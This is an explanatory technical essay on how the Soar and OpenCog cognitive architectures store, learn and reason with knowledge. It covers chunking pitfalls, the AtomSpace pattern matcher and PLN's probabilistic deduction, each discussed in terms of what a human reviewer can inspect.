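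| Chance | The substate chose an operator at random or by a learned number, so it could have reached another result | Soar flags such choices and doesn't store the rule |
| Something absent from the substate | The reasoning depended on the absence, but the chunk leaves out that test | A filter that rejects these chunks, or keeping the data in the higher state |
| Running out of options | The result depended on the agent having tried everything, which the chunk can't express | A special test, `^quiescence t`, that a rule can include to stop Soar learning from it |
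| Several facts behind one conclusion | The substate drew one conclusion from several facts, but the chunk fires once for each fact | Moving the conclusion to the higher state |
| Recalled knowledge | A fact from long-term memory shaped the reasoning, but the chunk doesn't require it, and the fact may change later | Recalling the fact into a higher state |

The problem with absence is easy to run into. Suppose a robot uses a substate to check a corridor and store a list of hazards, and a rule proposes driving on if the list is empty. Soar can't work out which facts in the higher state kept the list empty, so it leaves that test out of the chunk. Depending on what else the reasoning tested, the chunk may propose driving on under almost any conditions.

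Soar has a filter for this case, but it is permissive by default. The developers' reason is that many such tests are harmless, and some agents use them so often that rejecting them would prevent all learning. According to the manual, version 9.6.0 has no other filter of this kind, although the same chapter describes the check for chance as already working. Anyone relying on that check would need to test it in their installed version to confirm that it works.

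According to Laird, the new design guarantees that a chunk is consistent with the reasoning behind it and is as general as it can be without being over-general. The manual's list shows that this holds only if an agent's designers avoid certain patterns. Most of the remedies are advice on writing rules, so a reviewer has to check the hand-written rules for these patterns before trusting the chunks learned from those rules.

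Soar can also make a chunk too specific, for example when the reasoning involved arithmetic and Soar writes the exact numbers into the rule to keep it correct. This is much less dangerous, since the chunk fails to match and the agent has to reason through the problem again.

### Controlling and inspecting what Soar learns

Chunking is off by default. The command `chunk always` turns it on and `chunk never` turns it off. A programmer can also restrict it to chosen states. Even with chunking off, Soar builds a temporary rule, called a justification, whenever a substate produces a result, because it needs the rule to determine how long the result should last. Justifications disappear once they stop matching, but while they exist they can be over-general for some of the same reasons as chunks.

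With chunking on, `trace --learning 2` prints each new rule in full as Soar learns it, and `chunk interrupt on` stops the run after each one. A team could read every chunk before the agent acts on it, at least while the agent learns slowly. `chunk stats` counts some of the warning signs, such as chunks learned from reasoning that tested for the absence of something or used recalled knowledge.

The `explain` command shows where a rule came from, provided Soar was recording when it learned the rule. For the gripper chunk, `explain formation` lists the rule firing that produced the result and the five firings that led to it. A user can then open each firing and see, for every condition, whether the triple came from the higher state or from another rule, and which rule. `explain stats` shows that this chunk did not test for an absence in the substate. `visualize` draws the whole chain as a graph.

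A neural network has no comparable record of why it learned something. Still, according to the manual, the new analysis is complex enough to make it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", which is why the developers built the explainer. The explainer covers only reasoning that happened, so it won't list a prohibition if no rule created one on that occasion. The reviewer has to notice that the gripper chunk has no condition about hands.

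### Chunks that slow the agent down

A correct chunk can still do harm by taking too long to match. In 1990, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom described "expensive chunks", learned rules that make the agent slower than it was before learning. Kim and Rosenbloom explain in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* that even if learning speeds up an agent on average, one such rule could slow it down catastrophically at a crucial moment when it must react in real time.

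The main example is an agent that finds its way across a grid. Its rules propose a step to each neighbouring point, and a search-control rule ranks these proposals, favouring steps in the right direction. With suitable guidance, the agent's solving time grows in proportion to the length of the path. After a four-step journey, it learns a rule that is roughly "if a path of four steps leads from here to the goal, and this move is the first step, take it". To match that rule, Soar has to look for every path of four steps. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a single firing of the rule can take longer than all the reasoning it replaced.

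Kim and Rosenbloom measured matching effort by counting the partial matches that Soar builds while checking a rule's conditions. They converted reasoning into a rule one stage at a time to see where the count rose. In a two-step version of the grid task, the original reasoning took 16 partial matches. Removing the search-control rule raised this to 20, and merging the separate rules into one raised it to 22. In the last stage, Soar puts the conditions into a single sequence, and the count depends heavily on their order. One order for the grid rule took 16 partial matches, and the best took 6. In another example, the original reasoning took 43 partial matches, while three possible orders of the learned rule's conditions took 48, 50 and 64.

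Tambe and colleagues addressed the problem by restricting what rules can express. This keeps the work needed to match any rule proportional to its size, but Kim and Rosenbloom point out that a programmer may then need many more rules for the same task. They instead changed the learning method so that it keeps the search-control knowledge, merges equivalent partial matches, and preserves the structure of the original reasoning. They proved that matching a rule learned this way never takes more partial matches than the reasoning it came from.

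The proof applies when the agent uses the rule in the same situation in which it learned it. In a different situation, the agent might have found a method that takes less computation if the rule hadn't fired first. The rules are also more specific, so the agent may need more of them. The proof covers Kim and Rosenbloom's modified algorithm, not the chunking in current versions of Soar, which leaves out search-control knowledge by default. They found that this omission is one of three reasons learned rules can take a lot of computation. Laird reports that in tests of EBBS, the time saved was much greater than the time the analysis took. That is good evidence about typical performance, but it doesn't guarantee a response time.

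Having a lot of rules is less of a problem. Kim and Rosenbloom cite work by Doorenbos in which agents learned more than a million rules while the computation needed for matching grew more slowly than the number of rules.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning in Soar adjusts numbers inside existing rules. A programmer, or chunking, supplies evaluation rules that create numeric preferences. Each number estimates the total future reward from choosing a certain operator in a certain kind of situation. After the operator has been applied, Soar corrects the estimate. In the usual notation, one of the two update methods that Soar supports, SARSA, works like this:

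Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here Q(s, o) is the current estimate for operator o in situation s, and r is the reward received. Q(s′, o′) is the estimate for the next operator selected, o′, in the new situation s′. The discount rate γ determines how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate. The other method, Q-learning, replaces Q(s′, o′) with the highest estimate among the operators available in s′.

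Suppose a robot's rule gives "move forward fast" a value of 2 when an object is far away. The robot moves forward fast, receives a reward of 1, and then selects an operator with a value of 4. With α at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, the rule's new value is 2 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2), or 2.78. If several rules give values to the same operator, Soar adds those values to estimate the operator's value, and it updates all of them.

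A reviewer can still read the conditions of such a rule as easily as before and see that it concerns moving fast towards a distant object. The number is harder to interpret because a value of 2.78 could come from one large reward or many small ones, and the rule does not record which. The value also means little until the reviewer compares it with those of competing operators. Laird suggests using ordinary evaluation rules for known dangers such as collisions, and learned values only where there is real uncertainty. He says this can make learning much faster and dangerous behaviour less likely.

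The reward also needs checking. Rules create rewards, and Soar adds up all those present in a state, so a reviewer can at least read the rules to see what the agent is learning to pursue.

### Facts and episodes

Soar keeps general facts in semantic memory, as graphs like those in working memory. To retrieve one, a rule creates a cue, a partial description such as "a room with a trash can in it", and Soar returns the best match. If several facts fit, the choice depends on activation, a number that rises when the agent has used a fact recently or often, or when related things are in working memory. For example, "bank" may retrieve the financial institution in one context and the riverbank in another. Anyone can read the stored facts, but can't tell from them alone which one the agent will recall at a given moment. Laird also mentions noise in the activation, which makes recall even harder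 to predict.

Episodic memory holds the snapshots that Soar takes at the end of each decision. An agent can retrieve a snapshot from a partial description and then step forwards or backwards from it. Laird mentions using a sequence of episodes to reconstruct and debug an agent's behaviour, and episodic memory is probably the most useful record Soar keeps for an investigator. But a snapshot covers only the top state, so the look-ahead in S2 and S3 wouldn't appear. Designers can also exclude parts of the state to save space, and they usually leave out fast-changing sensor data, which an accident investigator might well want.

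Soar's chunks, facts and episodes are all readable, while reinforcement learning and activation produce numbers. These numbers are attached to readable items, which is an advantage over a neural network's weights, but they can still determine which operator Soar selects or which fact it recalls.

### An agent's record of its own processing

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) suggest giving agents more information about their own processing. The Common Model is an abstract design based on what the architectures Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have in common. Metacognition here means reasoning about one's own reasoning, memory or skills.

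They propose three additions. Each module would report on itself in working memory, such as when a retrieval fails or its result is uncertain. The agent would have an episodic memory of its past reasoning, and it would be able to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Soar already has much of this, since a substate describes why the agent is stuck and provides a place for imagined situations. It lacks the proposed report about working memory itself, which could include how desirable the current situation is.

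In one example, a robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after every item. When told to do better, it replays the task from episodic memory, detects that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns not to close the door while items remain. This analysis takes place in working memory, so a developer could follow it there too.

The proposal deliberately keeps long-term memories closed to the other modules. A developer can print all of a Soar agent's rules, but the agent can't read them. It has to infer what it would do from its memories, the situations it imagines and what others tell it. Laird and colleagues accept that an agent's beliefs about its own thinking may be partial or wrong. A reviewer would therefore still need to check such an agent's explanations of its actions against its rules.

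## How the AtomSpace stores and searches knowledge

A Soar agent can't read its own rules. The AtomSpace, OpenCog's graph database, stores rules in the same format as facts, so a program or a human reviewer can search both the same way. However, the format takes some time to learn, and the AtomSpace can contain statements that the system doesn't treat as true.

### Atoms and Values

The AtomSpace stores knowledge as Atoms, each of which is either a Node or a Link. A Node has a type and a name, such as ConceptNode "cat". A Link has a type and contains other Atoms, whose order is fixed in some types of Link and doesn't matter in others. Links have no names, so only a Link's type and contents distinguish it from other Links, according to *Atom types*, a page of OpenCog's wiki. People and programs write Atoms in a language called Atomese.

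The AtomSpace never holds two copies of the same Atom. According to OpenCog's *Node*, a program that adds ConceptNode "cat" a second time gets the existing Node back. Every statement about cats therefore leads to the same Node, which helps a reviewer find everything the system holds about cats. But a programmer can easily mix up the facts about two cats called Tom by writing each as ConceptNode "Tom", because both refer to the same Node. Atoms are unique only within a single AtomSpace, unless the builders set up extra software to coordinate several machines.

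Atoms are immutable, so a program can create or delete an Atom but can't change its type, name or contents. For each Atom, the AtomSpace keeps an index of the Links that contain it, called the incoming set, so a search can start at "cat" and go straight to the statements about cats.

Some data changes too fast for this treatment, so each Atom also has a small table of Values, which programs can overwrite at any time. A Value can hold numbers, text or other Values. A truth value is usually a pair of numbers, one for an estimated probability and one for how much evidence supports it. The AtomSpace doesn't index Values because, as *Value Flows* points out, indexing something like live sound or video is impossible in practice. A program that already has the Atom for a dog can look up its weight directly, but to find all dogs under 15 kg it has to check every dog. Similarly, a reviewer who wants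 every statement that the system rates above 90% likely has to check every statement, which is slow.

Overwriting a Value also erases the old number unless a program has saved it. In a mailing-list thread, *neon* (2018), Linas Vepštas, who maintains the AtomSpace, described a way to keep a history with Atoms. Each new version is a Link that contains the new data and the Link for the previous version. Nobody can alter an old entry without first deleting every Link built on it, so tampering would be hard to hide. Such a history would be useful to an accident investigator, but Vepštas said that no one was using the method.

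### One fact, and a statement about it

The traditional way to write "cats eat mice" in Atomese is:

```
(EvaluationLink
   (PredicateNode "eat")
   (ListLink
      (ConceptNode "cat")
      (ConceptNode "mouse")))
```

This is five Atoms: three Nodes and two Links. The PredicateNode names the relation. The ListLink puts the two concepts in order, because the order determines which one eats the other. The EvaluationLink applies the relation to the list.

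A Link can contain other Links, so the whole fact can be part of a larger statement, such as "Alice believes that cats eat mice":

```
(EvaluationLink
   (PredicateNode "believes")
   (ListLink
      (ConceptNode "Alice")
      (EvaluationLink
         (PredicateNode "eat")
         (ListLink
            (ConceptNode "cat")
            (ConceptNode "mouse")))))
```

This adds only four new Atoms. The inner EvaluationLink is the same Atom as before, because the AtomSpace keeps no duplicates.

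An ordinary graph can't express Alice's belief so directly. *Graphs, Metagraphs, RAM, CPU* (Vepštas, 2020) defines a graph as a set of vertices and a set of edges, each an ordered pair of vertices. "Cats eat mice" is then an edge from "cat" to "mouse" with the label "eat". Alice's belief would need an edge from "Alice" to that edge, but edges can end only at vertices. In a hypergraph, an edge can contain any number of vertices. The AtomSpace is a metagraph, in which an edge can also contain other edges, provided that no edge ends up inside itself.

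In an ordinary graph, a programmer can work around this by adding a vertex F1 to stand for the fact, connecting it to "eat", "cat" and "mouse", and drawing an edge from "Alice" to F1. Vepštas accepts that either format can represent the other, so the metagraph's advantage is convenience and efficiency. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) objects that software must treat extra vertices like F1 specially whenever it indexes or searches the graph.

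Vepštas also estimates that storing a hypergraph with a million vertices in an ordinary graph database takes about 32 megabytes of extra memory, multiplied by the average number of edges that contain a given vertex. He puts that average at around 200 for biological data, which makes the extra memory 6.4 gigabytes. Storing an ordinary graph with a million edges as a hypergraph takes only 8 megabytes extra. His draft includes a note that these figures should be "quadruple-checked", so they are best taken as rough.

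### Types

OpenCog's wiki documents more than 150 types of Atom, and developers can add their own. Types distinguish things that share a name. For example, ConceptNode "cat" represents the animal and WordNode "cat" represents the English word. Types can also limit a query to certain kinds of answer.

Many types perform operations as well as represent knowledge. Executing a PlusLink that contains the numbers 2 and 2 returns 4, because the type has C++ code that does the addition. Programmers can also define types for functions by specifying their inputs and outputs, much as in the programming language Haskell. Unlike Haskell, which checks types before a program runs, Atomese checks them during the run, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the system reaches the faulty expression.

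Type checking can catch a number where a concept belongs, but not a false statement, because "mice eat cats" contains exactly the same types as "cats eat mice".

### Searching with a pattern

The AtomSpace's pattern matcher answers queries. A query is itself a graph, with variables in place of some Atoms. An answer is a binding, which assigns one Atom to each variable so that the resulting graph is one the AtomSpace already contains.

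Suppose a farmer puts out poisoned bait for mice, and the AtomSpace holds six facts. Each line below is shorthand for an EvaluationLink like the one above:

```
eat(cat, mouse)
eat(owl, mouse)
eat(owl, frog)
eat(mouse, bait)
eat(frog, insect)
eat(cow, grass)
```

The farmer wants to know which animals eat something that eats the bait. In Atomese, the question has two clauses:

```
(MeetLink
   (VariableList (VariableNode "$X") (VariableNode "$Y"))
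   (AndLink
      (EvaluationLink
         (PredicateNode "eat")
         (ListLink (VariableNode "$X") (VariableNode "$Y")))
      (EvaluationLink
         (PredicateNode "eat")
         (ListLink (VariableNode "$Y") (ConceptNode "bait")))))
```

On its own, the first clause matches all six facts. But $Y has to stand for the same Atom in both clauses, so each of these six bindings also needs a particular second fact:

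| $X | $Y | Second fact needed | In the AtomSpace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | mouse | eat(mouse, bait) | Yes |
| owl | mouse | eat(mouse, bait) | Yes |
| owl | frog | eat(frog, bait) | No |
| mouse | bait | eat(bait, bait) | No |
| frog | insect | eat(insect, bait) | No |
| cow | grass | eat(grass, bait) | No |

The query has two answers, the cat and the owl, both found through the mouse. A search that starts from "bait" is faster because the incoming sets lead straight to the only animal that eats it. *Pattern Matcher Examples*, from the AtomSpace's code repository, compares clause matching to an inner join, an operation that combines tables in an ordinary database.

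Queries can also include an AbsentLink, which rejects a match if the AtomSpace contains a certain pattern, or an AlwaysLink, which requires every match to meet a condition. In OpenCog's example, an AlwaysLink finds the baskets that hold only red balls. A GreaterThanLink compares two numbers when the query runs, because no database could store every pair of numbers in which one is larger.

A test for absence checks only the facts that somebody has entered. If frogs do eat the bait but nobody has recorded it, a test using AbsentLink will classify frogs as safe, and the query above will miss the route from bait to frog to owl. Neither a missing fact nor a missing Soar rule causes an error message.

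### Present is not the same as true

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that frogs eat the bait, and a programmer records her belief in the format above. The recorded belief contains the Link for "frogs eat bait", so that Link is now in the AtomSpace too. The farmer's query then returns a third answer, owl by way of frog, although the programmer never meant to state that frogs eat bait.

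The pattern matcher searches only for a matching Atom. A user, Alex (2020), asked about related unexpected behavior in the mailing list thread *chainer and cog-execute ignore grounded atoms and assume erroneous (default) truth values*. Vepštas replied that the pattern matcher never changes truth values and rarely examines them. It checks whether patterns are present or absent, so anyone who wants a rule to check truth values has to write that check into the rule.

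A programmer can prevent the false answer by giving truth values to statements that the system accepts and having every query test for them, but the problem returns if even one query omits the test. It is probably safer to put Alice's beliefs in a separate AtomSpace. OpenCog lets one AtomSpace inherit the contents of another, and additions, deletions and new Values in the child do not change the parent. If Alice's beliefs are stored in the child, a query run on the parent never reaches them. Soar's substates also keep imagined situations apart from the real one, but Soar creates substates itself, while in OpenCog the programmer has to set up the separation.

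A printout can mislead a reader in the same way as the query's result. The line "frogs eat bait" is easy to read, but to find out whether the system relies on it, the reader has to look up its truth value, the Links that contain it, and the queries that might use it.

### Adding new facts by rewriting

So far the query only finds things. To make it add something, a programmer changes MeetLink to QueryLink and appends a second graph to fill in with each answer:

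```
(EvaluationLink
   (PredicateNode "at-risk-from")
   (ListLink (VariableNode "$X") (ConceptNode "bait")))
```

Running the query on the original six facts now adds two statements: cats are at risk from the bait, and so are owls. This is graph rewriting, and the QueryLink works as an if-then rule. *Folding and Unfolding on Metagraphs* (2020) splits the work between a MeetLink, which finds the bindings, and a PutLink, which then inserts them into the new graph. Older work, including *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), uses a BindLink for the same job.

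One rule's output can satisfy another rule's pattern. *Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (2018) describes a picture-search system that used BindLinks to store intermediate results for later queries, such as the fact that one object is to the right of another. The system could apply its rules repeatedly, adding the results to the AtomSpace each time.

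The AtomSpace keeps the results of a rewrite even after the facts behind them are deleted. If the farmer takes the bait away and a program deletes the fact that mice eat it, the two warnings stay until something deletes them too. Soar would withdraw an elaboration rule's conclusions as soon as the rule stopped matching.

The new statements also don't record where they came from. With Alice's false belief in the same AtomSpace, the rule reaches the owl twice, once through the mouse and once through the frog. Because Atoms are unique, the result is a single Link. A reviewer can't tell from that Link whether the warning rests on a fact or on Alice's mistake. A programmer who wants that information has to make the rule record it.

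### Why rules sit beside the facts

The farmer's rule is made entirely of Atoms, so the AtomSpace stores it with the facts about owls and mice. Vepštas contrasts this with ordinary databases, where administrators keep their scripts for restructuring the data outside the database. Atomese also has Atoms for arithmetic, conditions and stored state, so the graph can hold whole programs. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) describes Atomese as a language specialised in matching and transforming the metagraph.

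This design is mainly meant to let software choose and combine rules by searching for them. A reasoning program can look for a rule whose conclusion fits the pattern of another rule and chain the two. The AtomSpace also supports backward searches, in which a DualLink takes a statement without variables, such as "mice eat bait", and finds the stored patterns that match it.

The backwards search is probably the design's most useful feature for a reviewer. Before adding a fact, a reviewer could use it to find which stored rules the fact might affect. In Soar, this takes a search through the program from outside. But each backwards search covers only one step, so it can miss a rule that doesn't match the new fact but does match what another rule produces from it.

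Some rules also call code outside the graph. A GroundedSchemaNode names a function in Python, Scheme or C++, and executing the node runs that function. A person reading the Atom sees only the name and has to find the code elsewhere, as with Soar's `exec`. These calls can happen during a search, and *Pattern Matcher Examples* recommends them for controlling robots and game characters. So a query can move a robot arm, and a reviewer can't assume that an unfamiliar query is safe to run. A QuoteLink lets a search find other queries without running them.

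Atomese isn't meant for people to read, and its developers expect other programs to write and process most of it. OpenCog's wiki calls it "shockingly verbose". The farmer's short question, for example, took nine lines. Vepštas compares Atomese to the intermediate code that a compiler generates for its own use. A reviewer of a large AtomSpace would therefore need software to turn it into something easier to read.

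### Which parts are current

The EvaluationLink format above is still available, but the wiki now recommends a plainer one for simple graphs:

```
(EdgeLink
   (TagNode "eat")
   (ItemNode "cat")
   (ItemNode "mouse"))
```

OpenCog's *ItemNode* gives two reasons. The old types carry assumptions from logic, such as that a predicate is true or false, while a TagNode is only a label. An EvaluationLink also analyses its contents and stores the results, which wastes memory if nobody needs them.

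The pattern matcher treats ConceptNode "bait" and ItemNode "bait" as different Atoms, so the farmer's query would miss any fact in the newer format. A reviewer who searches an AtomSpace for everything about bait has to know every format its programmers have used.

Much of the older vocabulary belonged to software that nobody maintains. Besides Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the rule engine and the other "fossils", OpenCog's project page lists these abandoned parts of OpenCog Classic:

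- Ghost, for scripted conversation
- RelEx and R2L, which turned English sentences into Atoms
- the connection to ROS, a widely used set of robot software

The types that PLN used for logic, such as InheritanceLink ("a cat is an animal") and ImplicationLink, are obsolete as well. According to the wiki, they weren't necessarily bad ideas, but no maintained component defines or requires them. Most of the types for language are also obsolete, except for those of Link Grammar, a parser still in active use. Older documents can mislead readers about what is current. For example, SingularityNET's copy of the AtomSpace's introduction still lists the abandoned rule engine as a component.

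### The same fact in Soar and in Atoms

In the blocks world, Soar stores "A is on the table" as three triples, plus two that give the names:

```
(S1 ^ontop O1)
(O1 ^top-block B1)
(O1 ^bottom-block T1)
(B1 ^name A)
(T1 ^name TABLE)
```

The AtomSpace version also has five parts, but they form a single expression:

```
(EvaluationLink
   (PredicateNode "on-top")
   (ListLink
      (ConceptNode "A")
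      (ConceptNode "TABLE")))
```

Soar's O1 serves the same purpose as the extra vertex F1 in an ordinary graph, so a Soar programmer can also attach a belief to a relation. Alice's belief would point to O1, and the triple (S1 ^ontop O1) would exist only if A really was on the table. A rule that starts from S1 and follows ^ontop therefore doesn't reach a relation that Alice merely believes. The blocks-world format separates beliefs from facts without anything extra, whereas the Atomese format needs a truth value or a second AtomSpace.

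| Task | Soar triples | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole fact | Awkward: the reader has to follow identifiers such as O1 and B1 | Easy: the fact is one expression with names in it |
| See which thing is on top | Easy: the attributes label the two roles | The reader has to know what the order means |
| Keep apart two things with one name | Easy: they get different identifiers | The programmer has to invent different names |
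| Find everything about block A | Find the identifier with that name, then look for it elsewhere | Easy: follow the Node's incoming set |
| Find the rules that use a fact | A developer can search the program, but the agent can't | Easy: a query can do it from inside the system |

Moving the block is simple in Soar, where one rule removes the old relation and another adds the new one. In the AtomSpace, a program has to delete one Link and create another, or use a StateLink, a type of Link that replaces its old setting when given a new one.

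Soar's rules and the AtomSpace's queries find matches in much the same way, and in both, a variable must stand for the same thing in every condition. But Soar checks its rules whenever working memory changes, while an AtomSpace query runs only when a program executes it. The AtomSpace also has no fixed procedure for choosing between actions, so it has no "prohibit" filter. OpenCog's developers compare it to the core of an operating system, on which others build applications. Someone who wants to stop an OpenCog robot from moving its arm near a person has to put the ban in the program that decides what to execute, and check that no query can bypass the ban and move the arm.

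## How OpenCog reasons with uncertain knowledge and rewrites its own programs

A program that keeps a robot's arm away from people depends on information about whether a person is near. OpenCog Classic could infer this from other, uncertain facts. Its Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) made these inferences, while other components selected which facts to reason about and evolved small programs. Nobody maintains that code now, but it shows what can go wrong when a system reasons from readable statements. Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, raises a further difficulty because its programs can change their own rules.

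### Strength and confidence

PLN's simplest truth values are pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, calls the first number strength and the second confidence. Strength is usually a probability, and confidence measures how certain the system is of it. For example, <0.6, 1> means a probability of 0.6 known for certain, and <0.6, 0.2> means a weakly supported estimate of 0.6. If the confidence is 0, the strength is meaningless.

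Confidence depends on N, the amount of evidence behind the estimate:

confidence = N / (N + k)

The system's builders choose k, which controls how quickly confidence rises. If k is 10, then 10 observations give a confidence of 0.5, 90 give 0.9 and 990 give 0.99. If k is 1, 9 observations are enough for 0.9. A reviewer therefore needs to know k to tell how much evidence a confidence of 0.9 represents.

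Strength can also mislead a reader. In one of the book's examples, the statement that an animal called Stripedog is orange has a strength of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.99. There is no real doubt about the animal's colour, but it doesn't look orange at night, so only 80% of the observations show it as orange.

The book also lists several possible meanings of a 0.6 value for "Jim is tall". Jim might belong to the set of tall people to degree 0.6. He might share 60% of the properties of tall people, or have a 60% chance of being judged tall once more information comes in. The type of Link shows which meaning applies, so a reader has to know the types as well as the words.

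PLN more often uses an interval. The truth value <[0.8, 0.9], 0.9, 10> means there is a 90% chance that the system's estimate will lie between 0.8 and 0.9 after 10 more observations. PLN accepts some chance that its intervals are wrong in order to keep them narrower than strict worst-case bounds, which soon widen to cover everything from 0 to 1 as a program chains conclusions together. In the book's example, combining a statement at [0.8, 0.9] with another at [0.7, 0.8] gives a conclusion at about [0.62, 0.74].

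### Drawing a conclusion from two statements

PLN's basic step is deduction. From "A is a kind of B" and "B is a kind of C", it concludes that A is a kind of C. The strength of "A is a kind of B" is the share of A's members that belong to B.

Suppose a camera photographs the animals that visit a garden, and the system wants to know how likely a visitor is to be somebody's pet. Let A be the visitors, B cats and C pets. The system has these strengths:

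- s(AB) = 0.9, because 90% of the visitors are cats
- s(BC) = 0.8, because 80% of cats are pets
- s(B) = 0.1, because cats make up 10% of all the animals the system knows about
- s(C) = 0.2, because 20% of all those animals are pets

The formula for the strength of the conclusion is:

s(AC) = s(AB) s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) (s(C) − s(B) s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The first part covers visitors that are cats and comes to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rest covers the 10% of visitors that aren't cats. Pet cats make up 8% of all animals, so other pets make up 12%. Those pets are among the 90% of animals that aren't cats, so about 13% of non-cats are pets. This adds 0.1 × 0.133, or about 0.013, for a total of about 0.733.

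Anyone can check this by hand if they have the right formula. After deriving it, the book restates it once with s(C) s(BC) instead of s(B) s(BC). In the garden example, this misprint lowers the answer only to 0.724, a change few people would notice. If 30% of the visitors were cats, the correct formula would give 0.333 and the misprinted one 0.271. A programmer who copied the misprint would build a system that draws slightly wrong conclusions from true facts.

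The premises must also be consistent. If s(C) were 0.05, pet cats would make up 8% of all animals but all pets only 5%, which is impossible. The formula would give a negative share of pets among the animals that aren't cats. PLN can combine premises from different sets of observations, so a conflict like this could happen even if all the data were recorded correctly.

### A false conclusion from true premises

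If A is feral cats instead, s(AB) is 1, because every feral cat is a cat. As before, 80% of cats are pets. The second part of the formula is multiplied by zero, so PLN assigns a strength of 0.8 to the statement that feral cats are pets. The correct strength is close to 0, because feral cats live wild.

The formula assumes that, among cats, being feral makes no difference to the chance of being a pet. Statisticians call this assumption independence, and it is false here. A reviewer who checked the premises one at a time would find nothing to correct, because both are readable and true, and the mistaken assumption is in the formula rather than in any statement about cats.

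The same reasoning could be dangerous in a workshop. Suppose 95% of workers stay behind a safety barrier while a robot is on. Because every night-shift worker is a worker, PLN would assign a strength of 0.95 to the conclusion that night-shift workers stay behind the barrier, even if their job is to clean the robot.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that results will be inaccurate when there is a dependency the system doesn't know about, and call this "an unavoidable problem". In their example with small sets, half of A's members are in B, and half of B's members are in C. These premises can hold when A and C are the same set and also when they have no members in common, so the fraction of A's members that are in C could be 1 or 0.

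PLN's formula gives an average over all the arrangements that fit the premises. The book proves that this average is correct if every arrangement is equally likely, a reasonable assumption when nothing else is known. But everyday categories aren't random sets. People have a term for feral cats, for example, largely because those cats differ from pets. According to the book, a second formula that considers only sets with certain shapes should reduce the resulting errors in some circumstances.

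The confidence number probably won't reveal the mistake. It reflects how much evidence supports the premises, and a system that has observed thousands of cats could assign both high confidence. PLN lowers its confidence in a conclusion when uncertain premises might have distorted it, but in this example the premises aren't in doubt.

A programmer can adjust the formula to account for a known dependency, or add the statement that no feral cat is a pet. But someone has to notice each exception first, and a large AtomSpace could need many such corrections.

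### Chaining one inference to the next

Most questions take more than one step to answer. Forward chaining starts from stored facts, applies the rules that fit them, and adds the conclusions to the facts available for the next step. Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that could answer it.

Suppose a program asks whether feral cats are pets. Backward chaining could go like this:

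1. The software finds that the deduction rule could produce an answer, given some middle term X such that feral cats are X and X are pets.
2. It finds the statement that feral cats are cats, so X could be "cat".
3. It adds "cats are pets" to its list of goals. It tries this goal before the more general "X are pets", because a goal with fewer unknowns has fewer possible answers to search.
4. It finds that 80% of cats are pets, applies the formula and gets 0.8.

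In PLN, different chains of inference may give different answers to the same question, whereas in ordinary logic one valid proof is enough to settle it. Suppose the AtomSpace also holds the facts that all feral cats are animals living wild and that 1% of such animals are pets. With "animal living wild" as the middle term, the same formula gives 0.01. PLN then has to merge the two estimates or choose between them.

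The answer therefore depends on how long the software searches. Backward chaining stops when it reaches a conclusion whose confidence exceeds a set threshold. If the first chain produces one, PLN may return 0.8 without using the fact that feral cats live wild.

PLN can't examine every possible chain of steps in practice, because with ten ways to pursue each goal, a search six steps deep has a million chains. It therefore estimates the usefulness, u, of each possible next step, for example by dividing the expected quality of the result by the computing effort. It then chooses a step at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(u/T). A higher value of T, called the temperature, makes the choice more random. With two options rated 2 and 1, PLN picks the higher-rated one about 73% of the time if T is 1, and more than 99% if T is 0.2.

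Two runs that start from the same AtomSpace can follow different chains of inference and, if time is short, give different answers. Goertzel and colleagues say that their methods for narrowing the search are adequate only for fairly simple inferences. For the rest, they planned to rely on other components of the Novamente Cognition Engine, the system from which OpenCog grew.

Forward chaining has no question to guide it, so it also favours results that are likely to be interesting. One of the book's measures of interest compares a statement's actual truth value with the value PLN would infer without that statement. If the AtomSpace records that no feral cat is a pet, this statement scores very high, because PLN would otherwise infer 0.8. A reviewer could use the measure to list cases where observation contradicts inference, then look for similar exceptions that nobody has recorded.

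As backward chaining runs, it builds a tree of the Atoms and rules in each chain. A reviewer can use the tree to see that the answer of 0.8 came through "cat" and to recalculate it. The builders have to save the tree separately, as they do with other new Links. The tree covers only what the search reached, so a reviewer has to realise that the fact about living wild is missing.

### Deciding what to think about

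OpenCog Classic's attention system, economic attention allocation (ECAN), was meant to keep the search manageable. LittleSis' *OpenCog Foundation* describes it as using economic theory to control the explosion of possibilities during chaining. The amount of artificial currency an Atom holds represents its importance. Atoms earn currency when they prove useful, pay rent while they have the system's attention, and pass some currency to related Atoms. The system spends most of its effort on the Atoms with the most currency.

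ECAN could therefore affect the answer about feral cats without changing any fact or rule. If "cat" has come up often and "animal living wild" rarely, PLN is likely to try "cat" first and may stop there.

ECAN leaves a much less informative trace than chaining. A reviewer can read an Atom's current importance, but that number results from many small adjustments by different parts of the system. To find out why PLN did not use a fact at a particular time, the reviewer would need a log of how the importance of many Atoms had changed up to then.

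The designers wanted the components to affect one another, which Goertzel (2021) calls "cognitive synergy" in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. Inference, program learning and attention all work on the same graph and share unfinished results, so one can help when another gets stuck. This may well make the system more capable, but it also means a reviewer can't predict PLN's conclusions by studying PLN alone.

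### Evolving short programs

MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) learned programs from examples. According to an OpenCog blog post carried by Open Hub, it took a table of inputs and outputs and tried to find the simplest program that fit. It made random changes to candidate programs, scored the results, and built on the better ones.

Suppose it gets this table:

| Wears a collar | Lives indoors | Is a pet |
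|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The simplest program that fits is "an animal is a pet if it wears a collar". It is wrong about a wild wolf wearing a radio collar, but a person who reads the program can spot this mistake before anyone uses it and work out exactly what it will output for any animal.

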